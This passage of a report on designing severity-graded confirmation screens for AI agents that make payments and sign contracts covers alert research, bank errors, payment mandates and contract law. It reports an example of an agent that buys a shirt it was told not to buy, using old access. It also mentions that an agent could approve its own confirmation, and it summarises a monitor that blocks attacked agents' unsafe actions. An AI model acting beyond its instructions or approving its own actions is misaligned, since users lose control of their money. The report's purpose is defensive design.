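Urgency is less useful for grading an agent's actions. An aircraft keeps flying while the crew decides, but a confirmation step pauses the action until the user answers, so an $18,000 transfer can usually wait until morning. Ringing the user's phone at 3 a.m. would probably get a hasty answer. An audible alert makes more sense when waiting does harm, such as when the software detects someone emptying the account.

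The rule also requires a way to silence a faulty alert. The crew must not be able to use it by accident or by "habitual reflexive action", and the cockpit must show clearly that the alert is off. An "always allow" button on an agent's prompt fails the first condition because a user could click it by accident or out of habit. It would be safer to put the setting on a separate page and keep a notice visible while any check is off.

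These rules are based on the experience of regulators and manufacturers, and pilots train to respond to the alerts. People who shop with an agent get no such training, so the severity levels have to be obvious without it.

### Drug-interaction alerts in hospitals

Hospitals provide the closest thing to a field test of grading warnings by severity. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact dangerously with the patient's other drugs, the ordering software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert.

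*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity. Doctors there accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites these figures in arguing that hospitals should make critical alerts stand out.

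The 100% acceptance rate for the most severe alerts mostly reflects the software at that hospital, which did not let doctors override them. Doctors could override moderately severe alerts, so the figures for those are better evidence for grading. Doctors accepted 29% of them at the hospital with graded alerts and 10% at the other. But the hospitals also differed in their staff, patients and ordering systems, and any of these could explain part of the gap.

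Grading alerts by severity doesn't always have much effect. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno's result with a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than lower-severity ones.

Showing fewer alerts without changing their appearance also achieved little at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes an ordering system that showed alerts for allergies, duplicate orders and drug interactions in one window, in the same type and colour. The hospital then switched off all interaction alerts below "severe". Among orders with a single alert, this removed 69% of the interaction alerts, but acceptance of interaction alerts rose only from 2.1% to 3.9%. Acceptance of duplicate-order alerts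 stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21% to 18%. The researchers concluded that the hospital would probably also have to change how its alerts looked and behaved.

Override rates have remained high elsewhere. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) found a lower rate, 60%, in American primary care practices that had screened their alerts for importance.

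However, doctors who override an alert may still have taken it into account. The most common reason doctors in Medina gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and the second was that they would adjust the dose. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that the share of drug-interaction overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. An AI provider's approval rates are also hard to interpret, because users who approve an action despite a warning may have considered the warning first.

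### Drawing attention to the decisive field

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested ways to make people look at the one item in a dialog that should settle their decision. In one experiment, 2,277 people reviewing online games saw a dialog offering to install software. It listed the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft", with zeros in place of the o's.

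Another experiment tested the designs under heavy repetition by having 872 participants dismiss the same dialog as many times as they could. The decisive field showed only how many they had dismissed for about two and a half minutes, then changed to an instruction to press "No".

| Design | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Noticed the new instruction at once |
|---|---|---|---|
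| Plain dialog | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Field in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Moving highlight, then a delay | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Swipe the mouse across the field | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Retype the field | 60% | 32% | 74% |

In the plain dialog, the false name made almost no difference. Bright colour helped people the first time they saw it, but after many repetitions it was no better than the plain dialog. People could dismiss the coloured dialog faster and so saw it more often, but that doesn't fully explain the result. Even when the researchers limited it to 22 repetitions, about as many as people saw with the slower designs, only about a fifth noticed the change.

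The designs that made people wait or do something remained much more effective. Some of the advantage may come from annoyance, since people tired of swiping had more reason to try the other button.

Retyping the name made people look at it, but some installed the software anyway. Of the 96 people who saw the false name in this design, 31 retyped it and went ahead, and 23 of those could later pick the name out of a list. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the error often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Users of a payment agent may similarly assume their bank will stop anything fraudulent.

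Making approval harder also discourages people from approving things they might want. In a third experiment, with 573 people, a game requested access to the computer. Retyping cut approvals of a dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but also cut approvals of a harmless one from 57% to 23%. Extending the delay from five seconds to ten reduced approvals of both kinds by a similar proportion, so the longer wait seems to have put people off without helping them tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. However, the groups with added friction had only about 30 to 40 people each, and people who refused gave up only a game.

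The follow-up study *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) tested how repetition affects the designs by showing people the dialogs either a few times or many times. Some designs lost part of their effect with repetition, but the two that forced people to interact with the decisive field did not. The repetitions all came within one short session, so this result may not hold over months of use.

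### What each kind of difference adds

Wording does little to separate the severity levels. New wording alone barely changed what Chrome users did, and people confuse the labels CAUTION and WARNING. But wording can make a prompt less credible. If 2% of large payments are unwanted, a prompt headed "Danger" on every large payment is a false alarm 98% of the time. A prompt that states the consequence, such as "This sends $18,000, and you can't get it back", avoids this problem because it is true whether or not the payment is wanted.

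Colour and layout let people recognise a severity level before reading anything, if nothing else in the product looks the same. The colour and layout shouldn't push people towards refusing, since most actions are legitimate. Bravo-Lillo's results suggest that colour will lose much of its effect on anyone who sees it often, so level 4 also needs to work differently.

A confirmation on a separate device, such as the user's phone, looks different from the window in which the agent reports its progress, and the agent can't answer it. If the confirmation appeared in a browser the agent controls, the agent could click "Approve" or type whatever the confirmation asks for. But an ordinary phone notification is easy to miss. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who received an average of 26 notifications a day. It would be better for the notification to open a full screen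 in the bank's or provider's app. This case for a second device rests on reasoning, since Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested only dialogs on a computer.

A forced delay should apply only to approval, so that people can refuse immediately, as they could in Bravo-Lillo's dialogs. Five seconds is a reasonable starting point. The delay is more useful if something draws attention to the amount or payee during it.

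If people have to type something, it should be a detail that changes from one request to the next. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a Japanese hospital where doctors entered a password to override an alert. Typing a password takes effort, but people can do it without reading the alert, and the same is true of a fixed word such as "confirm". Typing the amount, such as "18,000", or the payee's name at least requires looking at the payment.

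In a stricter version, the user would type the amount from the invoice before the screen showed it, and the software would compare it with the payment request. Someone who typed $1,800 would then discover that the agent was about to send $18,000. This is untested and would be tiresome for routine payments, but it would catch errors that copying the amount from the screen can't. People who find typing difficult will need an alternative, such as saying the amount aloud.

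Review by a second person takes the most staff time, so a designer should reserve it for actions that the first person has already approved. In the teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), pharmacists reviewed some of the severe alerts that doctors had overridden. They recommended a change in 3.2% of these cases, and doctors accepted 79% of the recommendations, which works out to about one changed prescription for every 40 reviews. That many reviews per change could be worthwhile when the stakes are high, as with payments of $18,000, but not for orders of printer paper.

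### A display for each level

The table applies these findings to the four-level scale. Cloudscape Design System, Amazon's guidance, also recommends typed confirmation for irreversible actions and advises against preselecting the approval button for any risky action.

| Level | Display | Required response | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, trivial | An entry in a log that the user can open | None | The action goes ahead |
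| 2, minor | One line in the conversation, in the ordinary style; two small buttons if the agent needs to ask | None, or one click | The action goes ahead if the user clearly asked for it; a question expires and the agent leaves that step out |
| 3, serious | A panel over the page with an amber border and the amount and recipient in large type | Approve or refuse, with neither selected; approval becomes available after a few seconds | The action doesn't happen; the request expires, and the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on it |
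| 4, critical | A full red screen on a separate device, in a layout that the product uses for nothing else | Type the amount and the payee's name, or the total cost and end date of a contract; a limit, delay or second person also applies | The action doesn't happen; the request expires, and the user gets a message saying so |

At levels 3 and 4, closing the window counts as a refusal. The screen should show the expiry time, and if the user doesn't respond, the agent should not resend the same request every few minutes.

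A household should see level 4 requests no more than about once a month, and level 3 requests perhaps once or twice a week. These figures are a judgement based mainly on Chrome's certificate warning, which most users see at most once a month and whose new layout kept its benefit for months. If 2% of level 4 requests were unwanted, a person who saw one request a month would encounter an unwanted one about every four years.

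In a firm, the limit should apply to each approver. If an accounts clerk would see ten red screens a day, the firm should raise its dollar thresholds or let the agent make certain regular payments without asking. Similarly, a household whose $2,500 rent would reach level 4 every month could avoid this by giving the agent a standing permission limited to that landlord and that amount.

### How the levels stop working

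A designer can create more levels than people can distinguish. With six shades between yellow and red, users would have to make finer distinctions than they manage with CAUTION and WARNING. The software can use as many grades as it needs internally, but users should have to recognise only a few. In the table above, only levels 3 and 4 interrupt the user.

Ordinary actions can also end up in the top level. The teaching hospital's software produced 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021, and doctors overrode 88% of them. Half of the alerts concerned a single combination of blood thinners. The software looked for interacting prescriptions over too long a period and didn't take account of each patient's condition. A single overly broad rule about new payees could likewise fill an agent's top level with ordinary payments. Providers should count their level 4 requests by cause every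 month and correct any rule that produces a large share of them, particularly since providers may have a legal motive to grade actions too high.

About one man in twelve has trouble telling some colours apart, usually reds and greens, so colour alone can't distinguish severity levels for everyone. The FAA requires other cues on cockpit displays that have only one colour, and suggests shape, size and position. An agent's severity levels should likewise remain distinct in a black-and-white screenshot. For people who use a screen reader, which speaks the text aloud, the warning should state the stakes and the amount first.

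People can also get used to steps meant to slow them down. In Bravo-Lillo's experiment, the median time to swipe across the field was 37 seconds on the first attempt and under five with practice. Much of that drop is harmless, since people had learned how to swipe, but they can also learn to copy a payee's name without thinking. Asking sometimes for the amount and sometimes for the payee may slow this habituation, much as varying a warning's appearance does, though nobody has shown that either keeps working for years.

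People may also try to avoid the extra steps. Someone tired of typing payee names might tell the agent to pay a $3,000 invoice in two halves, each of which would be level 3 by itself. The software grades payments by the running total for each payee, so the second half will still bring up the red screen.

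## Writing the confirmation for a payment or a contract

A red confirmation screen that makes someone type the amount will still fail if its figures are missing, wrong or hard to compare with what the person meant to do. Citigroup made two very costly mistakes this way, one in share trading and one in loan payments. Neither involved an AI agent, and in both cases someone clicked through a confirmation before the money moved.

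### A $58 million order that became $444 billion

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order software had one field for the value of the shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software built an order worth $444 billion across 349 stocks.

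The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes the three screens that the trader then saw.

1. The order screen showed the true value in several fields, but the trader checked only one. That field should have multiplied the units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected.
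2. A warning box listed 711 messages, with 18 visible at a time. Reading the rest would have meant scrolling through another 39 screenfuls, and the software didn't require it. The message about the order's total value said only that the total "cannot be found", because of the missing price. The two buttons were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader clicked the first.
3. A final confirmation showed the number of stock orders that remained, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. Fixed limits that no trader could override had removed the other 58. The trader clicked "OK".

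The software sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order 14 minutes later. Citigroup lost $48 million, and two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million for this and other failures in its trading controls.

The last screen is the most instructive because it correctly showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. By then the trader had checked a number that looked right and dismissed hundreds of warnings, and the screen gave nothing to compare the total with. The order software had no way to detect that the trader meant $58 million, but it could have shown the size of a normal order. An agent usually has its user's request on record, so its confirmation can show the request next to the action.

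The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 of the 711 messages concerned limits the trader could not override. Those messages needed no decision but appeared in the same list as those that did. An agent's confirmation should leave out anything the software has already blocked.

A fixed limit on the order's total value would have stopped the whole trade. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and its London desk added a $4 billion limit eleven days after the mistake.

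### Three approvals for one Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank, which was handling a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Staff entered the payment as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then tried to divert the principal to an internal account. This required three settings, but they used only one, so the bank sent the lenders almost $900 million of its own money.

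One person entered the payment, another checked it, and a senior manager gave the final approval. All three believed that the one setting was enough. The trial judge found that the software warned that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but didn't state the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning would also have been true of the correct payment. On appeal, the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) left the substance of the judge's findings unchanged.

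The reviewers needed to see the result of the settings they were looking at. A useful warning would have shown that almost $900 million was about to leave the bank and that the interest due was $7.8 million. Anyone who knew the purpose of the payment could have spotted the error without understanding the software.

Lenders refused to return about $500 million that Citibank had paid them by mistake in the Revlon case. Citibank lost at trial but won on appeal in September 2022, partly because the lenders had enough warning signs to suspect a mistake. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reports that Citibank had settled with all ten lenders by that December, more than two years after the payment. The Revlon payment was not unique. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) mentions five mistaken transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars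 each that had become public since 2014.

### Testing a confirmation that includes the history

Citibank's reviewers lacked one number they needed. When an agent acts, the missing fact may come from several steps earlier, as it did when an agent copied raw invoice data into a file with a harmless-sounding name. Hossain and colleagues designed a confirmation for such cases, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger.

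In the invoice example, the ledger first shows the user's instruction to send "summary totals only". Below that, it shows the file's history beside the exact transfer the agent requested. A statement just above the buttons explains that the attachment contains data built from raw invoice rows and that the transfer would send that data to the auditor. The steps that support this statement are highlighted, and the reviewer can open them. The ledger doesn't indicate that the transfer breaks the instruction, so the reviewer has to judge whether it does.

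The researchers compared it with three simpler confirmations. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each design. Each person judged 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in all.

| Confirmation | Information shown | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time | Effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
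| Conventional | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | Also the exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | Also the user's instruction and every earlier step, in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

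Most of the improvement came from the additional information. Moving from the conventional prompt to the log cut the unsafe approval rate by 22.5 percentage points, and reorganising the same facts into the ledger cut it by another 8.3 points.

The improvement from the log to the ledger could be due to chance. People with the log approved 39 of 120 unsafe proposals and people with the ledger approved 29, a difference of half an approval per person. Two or three unusually careless people in the log group could account for it. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduces unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may be much better than the log or slightly worse. They didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

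For some unsafe proposals, people could see the problem only by connecting several intermediate steps. The ledger showed no advantage for these proposals, since people approved 7 of 30 with either design. A single statement may be too short to explain a long chain of steps.

People took about 17 seconds longer with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, or 14 cents of their time at $30 an hour. They also refused about 6 percentage points more of the legitimate proposals. Suppose again that 2% of payments are unwanted, and that each needless refusal costs $2. On a $40 order, the ledger would then save about 25 cents in expected losses, roughly what it costs in time and needless refusals. On an $18,000 transfer, it would save about $111. The full version is therefore worth building for levels 3 and 4, but a level 2 question can stay at one line.

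These savings are rough estimates because half of the proposals in the study were unsafe. Unsafe proposals are rare in normal use, and people who almost never see one will probably examine the screen less closely.

The participants also saw only correct statements of the combined effect, which a real product would have to work out itself. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent has derived from which others. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and 5 of 120 harmless actions. When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. Automatic blocking prevented a larger share of the harm than the confirmation did, which is a reason to use the confirmation screen for cases the software can't settle.

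### What to put on the screen

The ledger study and the two bank failures suggest six rules.

1. Quote the user's instruction word for word, with its date. The user can then compare the action with the original request, even weeks later. The instruction matters to software too. When Hossain and colleagues stopped their monitor from checking actions against it, the share of multi-step violations that it caught fell from 86% to 38%.
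2. Take the action from the payment request or the contract itself, not from the agent's summary.
3. State the combined effect in one sentence near the buttons, including earlier payments and future obligations.
4. Link each statement to its evidence, such as the invoice or the clause, but put the decisive fact on the screen itself, since few people open links.
5. Show missing information as missing. Citigroup's software replaced a missing price with −1 and produced a number that looked right. "Price unavailable" would have sent the trader to another field.
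6. Void the approval if any detail changes, and ask again.

The sixth rule matters because the action that a system carries out can differ from the one that the user saw and approved.

A wrong statement of the combined effect can also do harm. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident summary too much, and suggest testing whether reviewers notice deliberately false ones. Until someone does this, it is safer to generate the statement from recorded facts with ordinary code wherever possible.

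The whole confirmation has to fit on one screen without scrolling. About eight short lines is a sensible maximum, though nobody has tested that number. The designer should remove any line that could not change anyone's decision.

### Binding the approval to the amount and payee

Banks in Europe already apply the sixth rule to many online payments. The legal term is dynamic linking, and the requirement has applied since September 2019.

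1. The bank shows the customer the amount and the payee.
2. The customer approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the bank's system produces a code for that amount and that payee.
3. If either detail changes afterwards, the code stops working and the customer has to approve again.

Banks can skip the procedure for some payments, including certain small ones and repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee.

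An agent's provider can check that every detail of an action still matches what the user approved. When the user approves, the software computes a hash of the payment request or contract, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. Just before the action runs, the payment service computes the hash again and refuses to proceed if the two differ.

This protects an approval from later changes, but it doesn't check whether the approved details were right. For example, Citigroup's trader could have received a valid code for the mistaken $196 billion.

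Confirmation of Payee, which UK banks introduced in 2020, checks whether the payee's name matches the account number. The customer enters both, and the customer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they match. The result can be a match, a close match, no match or "check unavailable". With a close match, the customer also sees the real name on the account. Customers can usually go ahead with the payment whatever the result. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025.

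The check shows whose account it is, but not whether the customer owes that person money. A fraudster who opens an account in the name of a fake building firm will pass it. A payment will also pass if the agent copies both the name and the account number from a forged invoice, as long as the forger used the name on the account. The agent's software should therefore take the name from the user's own contacts or earlier payments when it can, and take only the account number from the invoice.

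### What a signed mandate records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the user authorised the agent to buy. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure sign-in. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate, which are digitally signed records that other companies can check. The checkout mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may pay.

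If the user is present, a purchase works like this.

1. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs its contents and price.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model.
3. The user reads the details there and approves.
4. The software signs both mandates and ties them to the seller's basket with a hash.
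5. The seller and the payment companies verify the mandates before the purchase goes through.

ChatGPT Wallet has a similar approval step. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that users review the items and the total, choose a card and approve with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never gets the card details. A fingerprint is good evidence of who approved a purchase, but it doesn't show that the person read the total.

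AP2 also lets an agent buy while the user is away. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user approves that description along with a set of limits. In the sample data, the agent has an hour to buy one named pair of shoes from one seller for up to $200. It finds them for $199 and signs the purchase itself, and the other companies check the purchase against the limits. Limits can also cover the total budget, the dates and the number of repeat payments. A seller that isn't sure it can supply what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm.

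The agent writes the mandates, so if it misinterprets a request, the mistake goes into the text that the user approves. As Wagman points out, a signature proves what someone authorised, but not that the agent interpreted their preferences correctly, acted in their interest or was free of outside incentives. The trusted surface should therefore show the user's original request above the agent's version. AP2's published fields for the two mandates don't include the user's own words, so the provider would have to add them.

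In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, using access to the shop that the user granted weeks earlier. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment company has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The article proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies can check, such as "no purchase", and have the user approve those limits before the agent starts.

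Mandates also suit purchases better than long contracts. A payment mandate has fields for the payee, amount, payment method and date, but none for a notice period or a renewal. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which works with AP2, requires the checkout mandate to include the seller's full checkout response, so the signed record contains the renewal terms only if the seller includes them in that response. The user will see those terms only if the screen also displays them.

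### An $18,000 transfer

Suppose that a user has had a roof replaced and asks an agent to pay the last invoice. The agent finds the invoice in the user's email. A poor confirmation might read:

> Your agent is ready to complete the payment to Hartley Builders. All details have been checked and everything looks good.
>
> [Cancel] [OK]

Here is a better one, which would appear as a red screen on the user's phone:

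> Send $18,000 to the account ending 6614? You can't get it back.
>
> This account is new. Your two earlier payments to Hartley Builders went to an account ending 2207.
>
> Name on the new account: your bank couldn't check it.
>
> You asked on 2 December: "Pay Hartley's final invoice for the roof."
>
> With this payment you will have paid Hartley Builders $30,000. You accepted a quote for $30,000.
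>
> See the invoice | See earlier payments
>
> To approve, type the amount and the payee's name. If you don't answer by 5 p.m. today, no money will move.
>
> [Don't send] [Send $18,000]

The amount and the name are right. The only sign of trouble is the account number, which a fraudster may have changed on the invoice. The user has no way to discover this from the first version, but with the second they can check by calling the builder on a phone number they already have.

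| Poor version | Better version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no amount | Begins with the amount and says that the payment is final | The Revlon warning also left out the amount |
| Names the payee | Gives the account and how it differs from earlier payments | Money goes to an account, and anyone can put a familiar name on an invoice |
| Says that everything looks good | Says that the bank couldn't check the name | The agent's assurance is weak evidence and may discourage checking |
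| Mentions "the payment" | Quotes the request | The user can see whether this is the payment they asked for |
| Treats the payment in isolation | Compares the running total with the quote | An overpayment would be obvious, even if each payment looked reasonable |
| "OK" and "Cancel" | "Send $18,000" and "Don't send" | Each button states its effect, even to someone who skipped the text |

Typing the payee's name wouldn't reveal this fraud, because the name hasn't changed. The screen therefore puts the line about the new account straight after the amount. It could leave that line out for accounts the user has paid before, which would make the line more noticeable when it does appear.

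The better version never says that the payment is fraudulent, because builders do change banks and most payments to new accounts are presumably genuine.

Except for the quote, ordinary code can fill in every line of this screen from the payment request, the bank's answer, the user's message and the payment history. The quote is available only if someone recorded it when the user accepted it. If no one did, the screen should show that there is no record.

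### A 24-month contract that renews automatically

Now suppose that the owner of a small firm asks an agent to find an office cleaner, and the agent negotiates the two-year contract at $400 a month from the earlier grading example. A poor confirmation might read:

> Good news! BrightSpace can start cleaning your office on 1 February for just $400 a month. Would you like to accept?
>
> [View terms] [Accept]

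A better one would read:

> Accept a two-year contract with BrightSpace Cleaning for a total of $9,600?
>
> You asked on 1 December: "Find an office cleaner for about $400 a month. I want to be able to stop if they're no good."
>
> Payments: $400 a month from 1 February 2027 to 31 January 2029.
>
> If you stop early, you still owe the remaining months (clause 9).
>
> The contract renews for another year, at $4,800, unless you cancel in writing by 2 December 2028 (clause 11).
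>
> Missing: the contract includes "Service Conditions" that BrightSpace hasn't sent.
>
> To accept, type the total cost and the end date. If you don't answer by noon on Monday, the agent won't accept.
>
> [Don't accept] [Ask for different terms] [Accept for $9,600]

The first version accurately gives the price as $400 a month and puts the terms behind a button, but almost nobody would open them. The user would be deciding about $400 when the commitment is $9,600.

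Quoting the request exposes the main problem, which is that the agent met the price requirement but ignored the one about being able to stop. A reader who sees the request two lines above clause 9 is unlikely to miss the conflict, whereas the friendly summary repeats only the part the agent got right.

The contract probably gives the cancellation deadline as something like "60 days before the end of the term". The better version gives a calendar date because few people would work it out, and the agent can set a reminder for November 2028 once the user accepts. It lists the renewal cost separately from the $9,600 because the user can still avoid the renewal. Someone who forgets to cancel will pay $14,400 in all.

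The agent should rarely need the line about missing documents, because it ought to request the "Service Conditions" before it asks for approval. If BrightSpace won't supply them, the user needs to know that they would be agreeing to terms that neither they nor the agent has read.

An "Ask for different terms" button gives the user an option besides refusing the deal or accepting a bad one. Here the user would naturally ask for a three-month trial, which would be harder to do on a screen with only "Accept" and "Refuse" buttons. The provider could also learn what its agent tends to get wrong by recording which terms users ask to change.

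The contract screen is harder to produce reliably than the payment screen because a language model has to read the contract. This model should be separate from the one that negotiated and should not see the seller's messages, so that it doesn't inherit the agent's assumptions. The provider can give it a fixed list of questions about total cost, length, early exit, renewal, price increases and missing documents. It should cite a clause for each answer, and ordinary code can check that the clause exists and contains the figures in the answer. If the model finds nothing about price increases, the screen should show "not found", because leaving the item out would suggest that the price can't rise.

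The approval should apply only to the exact text of the contract. If BrightSpace returns a version with a price of $420 a month or a notice period of 90 days, the hash will no longer match and the agent will have to ask again. The new screen should show the change first, because a user who remembers approving the contract on Friday won't read the whole thing again on Monday.

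## What current law makes of a warning or an approval

The law usually treats an action that a user approved as the user's own. If the small firm's owner types the total and accepts the cleaning contract, for example, BrightSpace can prove that a person agreed to pay $9,600. Few laws shift a loss onto people merely for clicking past a warning, so ignoring one has less legal effect than designers might expect.

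Legislators wrote most of these rules before AI agents existed, and courts have decided very few cases about AI agents. Many of the answers below are therefore predictions about how judges will apply older law.

### Contracts made through software in the US

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to begin or answer a transaction without a person's review. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) concludes that today's AI agents arguably qualify. If so, a user can't get out of a purchase just because the agent never asked for confirmation.

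The official comments on the statute treat such a program as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. Under the comments, the intention behind the contract comes from the "programming and use" of the machine. Proskauer points out that this assumes the programmer and the user want the same thing. But an AI provider could design a shopping agent to favour a partner's shop even when the user would get a better price elsewhere.

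UETA leaves open what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions, as Heyneman's did. If the agent were a human employee, US courts would ask whether Heyneman had authorised the deal or had led the other side to believe that he had. The organisers could argue that he sent the agent to negotiate for him. He could reply that nothing he did suggested the agent could promise 24,000 francs. If a court treats the agent purely as a tool, he may lose this defence, because a tool such as a fax machine has no authority to exceed. No US court has settled which approach applies.

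Firms have had little success in blaming their own software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have checked one part of the website against another. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it doesn't bind other courts. Still, it suggests that linking to the correct terms may not protect a firm that shows a customer a misleading summary.

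### Undoing a mistake

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel the effect of a mistake in an automated transaction if they meet certain conditions in order.

1. The individual made the error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, for instance by ordering 100 boxes of paper from a shop's website instead of 10.
2. The electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
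3. On learning of the error, the individual promptly tells the other party about it and explains that they didn't intend to be bound.
4. The individual takes reasonable steps to return what they received, or to destroy it if the other party asks.
5. The individual hasn't used or benefited from what they received.

A seller can't remove this right through its terms and conditions, but it can give the customer a chance to prevent the error. The official comments give the example of a confirmation screen that repeats the order before the customer sends it. A customer who clicks "Confirm" on that screen without reading it probably loses the right. The statute requires only an opportunity, and courts have yet to decide how good it must be, so a screen as cluttered as the one Citigroup's trader dismissed might or might not count.

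Lawyers disagree about whether section 10 covers errors by the user's own AI agent. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They argue that the customer can reverse the purchase if the agent offered no way to catch the mistake, and they advise providers to let customers review orders. But section 10 refers to an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's agent. In the mug example, the individual made no error, and the shop may well have shown a basket page that the agent clicked through. The wording better fits the narrower reading, that section 10 doesn't cover errors by the user's own agent. Stern and Greenwood call the rules "largely untested".

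A review step is worth building under either interpretation, though it also helps the seller, because a customer who could have corrected the order and didn't has arguably adopted it.

Firms that trade with each other can use a different part of section 10. If they have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that firm can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. Two firms could, for example, agree that a purchasing agent's order takes effect only after the seller sends the quantity and total back to a named employee.

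Where section 10 doesn't help, the ordinary law of mistake applies. Under the usual US test, a mistaken party can escape the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and had a serious effect, and if that party didn't bear the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair. Stern and Greenwood give the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would have reason to know of the mistake only if something pointed to it, such as a mention of the Texas conference in the booking.

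Deciding what a party knew is harder when software acted on both sides. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault had caused trading programs to buy and sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer on the winning side had known when writing the software. The programmer hadn't known of any mistake, so the court held that the exchange was wrong to cancel the trades. This test suits a program with fixed rules but is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody decides in advance what the model will offer.

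### The European order button

EU law also requires online sellers to let customers find and correct input errors before they order. Businesses can agree between themselves to drop the requirement, and it doesn't apply to contracts made entirely by email. It therefore wouldn't cover a cleaning contract that an agent makes entirely by email.

EU consumer law goes further than UETA by specifying what the final screen must show. Directly before the consumer orders, the seller must display the main features of the purchase, the total price and the length of the contract. The order button must carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the button doesn't, the order doesn't bind the consumer.

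The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule strictly in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022). A man reserved four hotel rooms through Booking.com by clicking a button labelled "complete booking" in German. He never arrived, and the hotel charged him €2,240. The Court held that only the words on the button count, so the rest of the page couldn't make up for an unclear label. It left the German court to decide whether people understand "booking" as a promise to pay.

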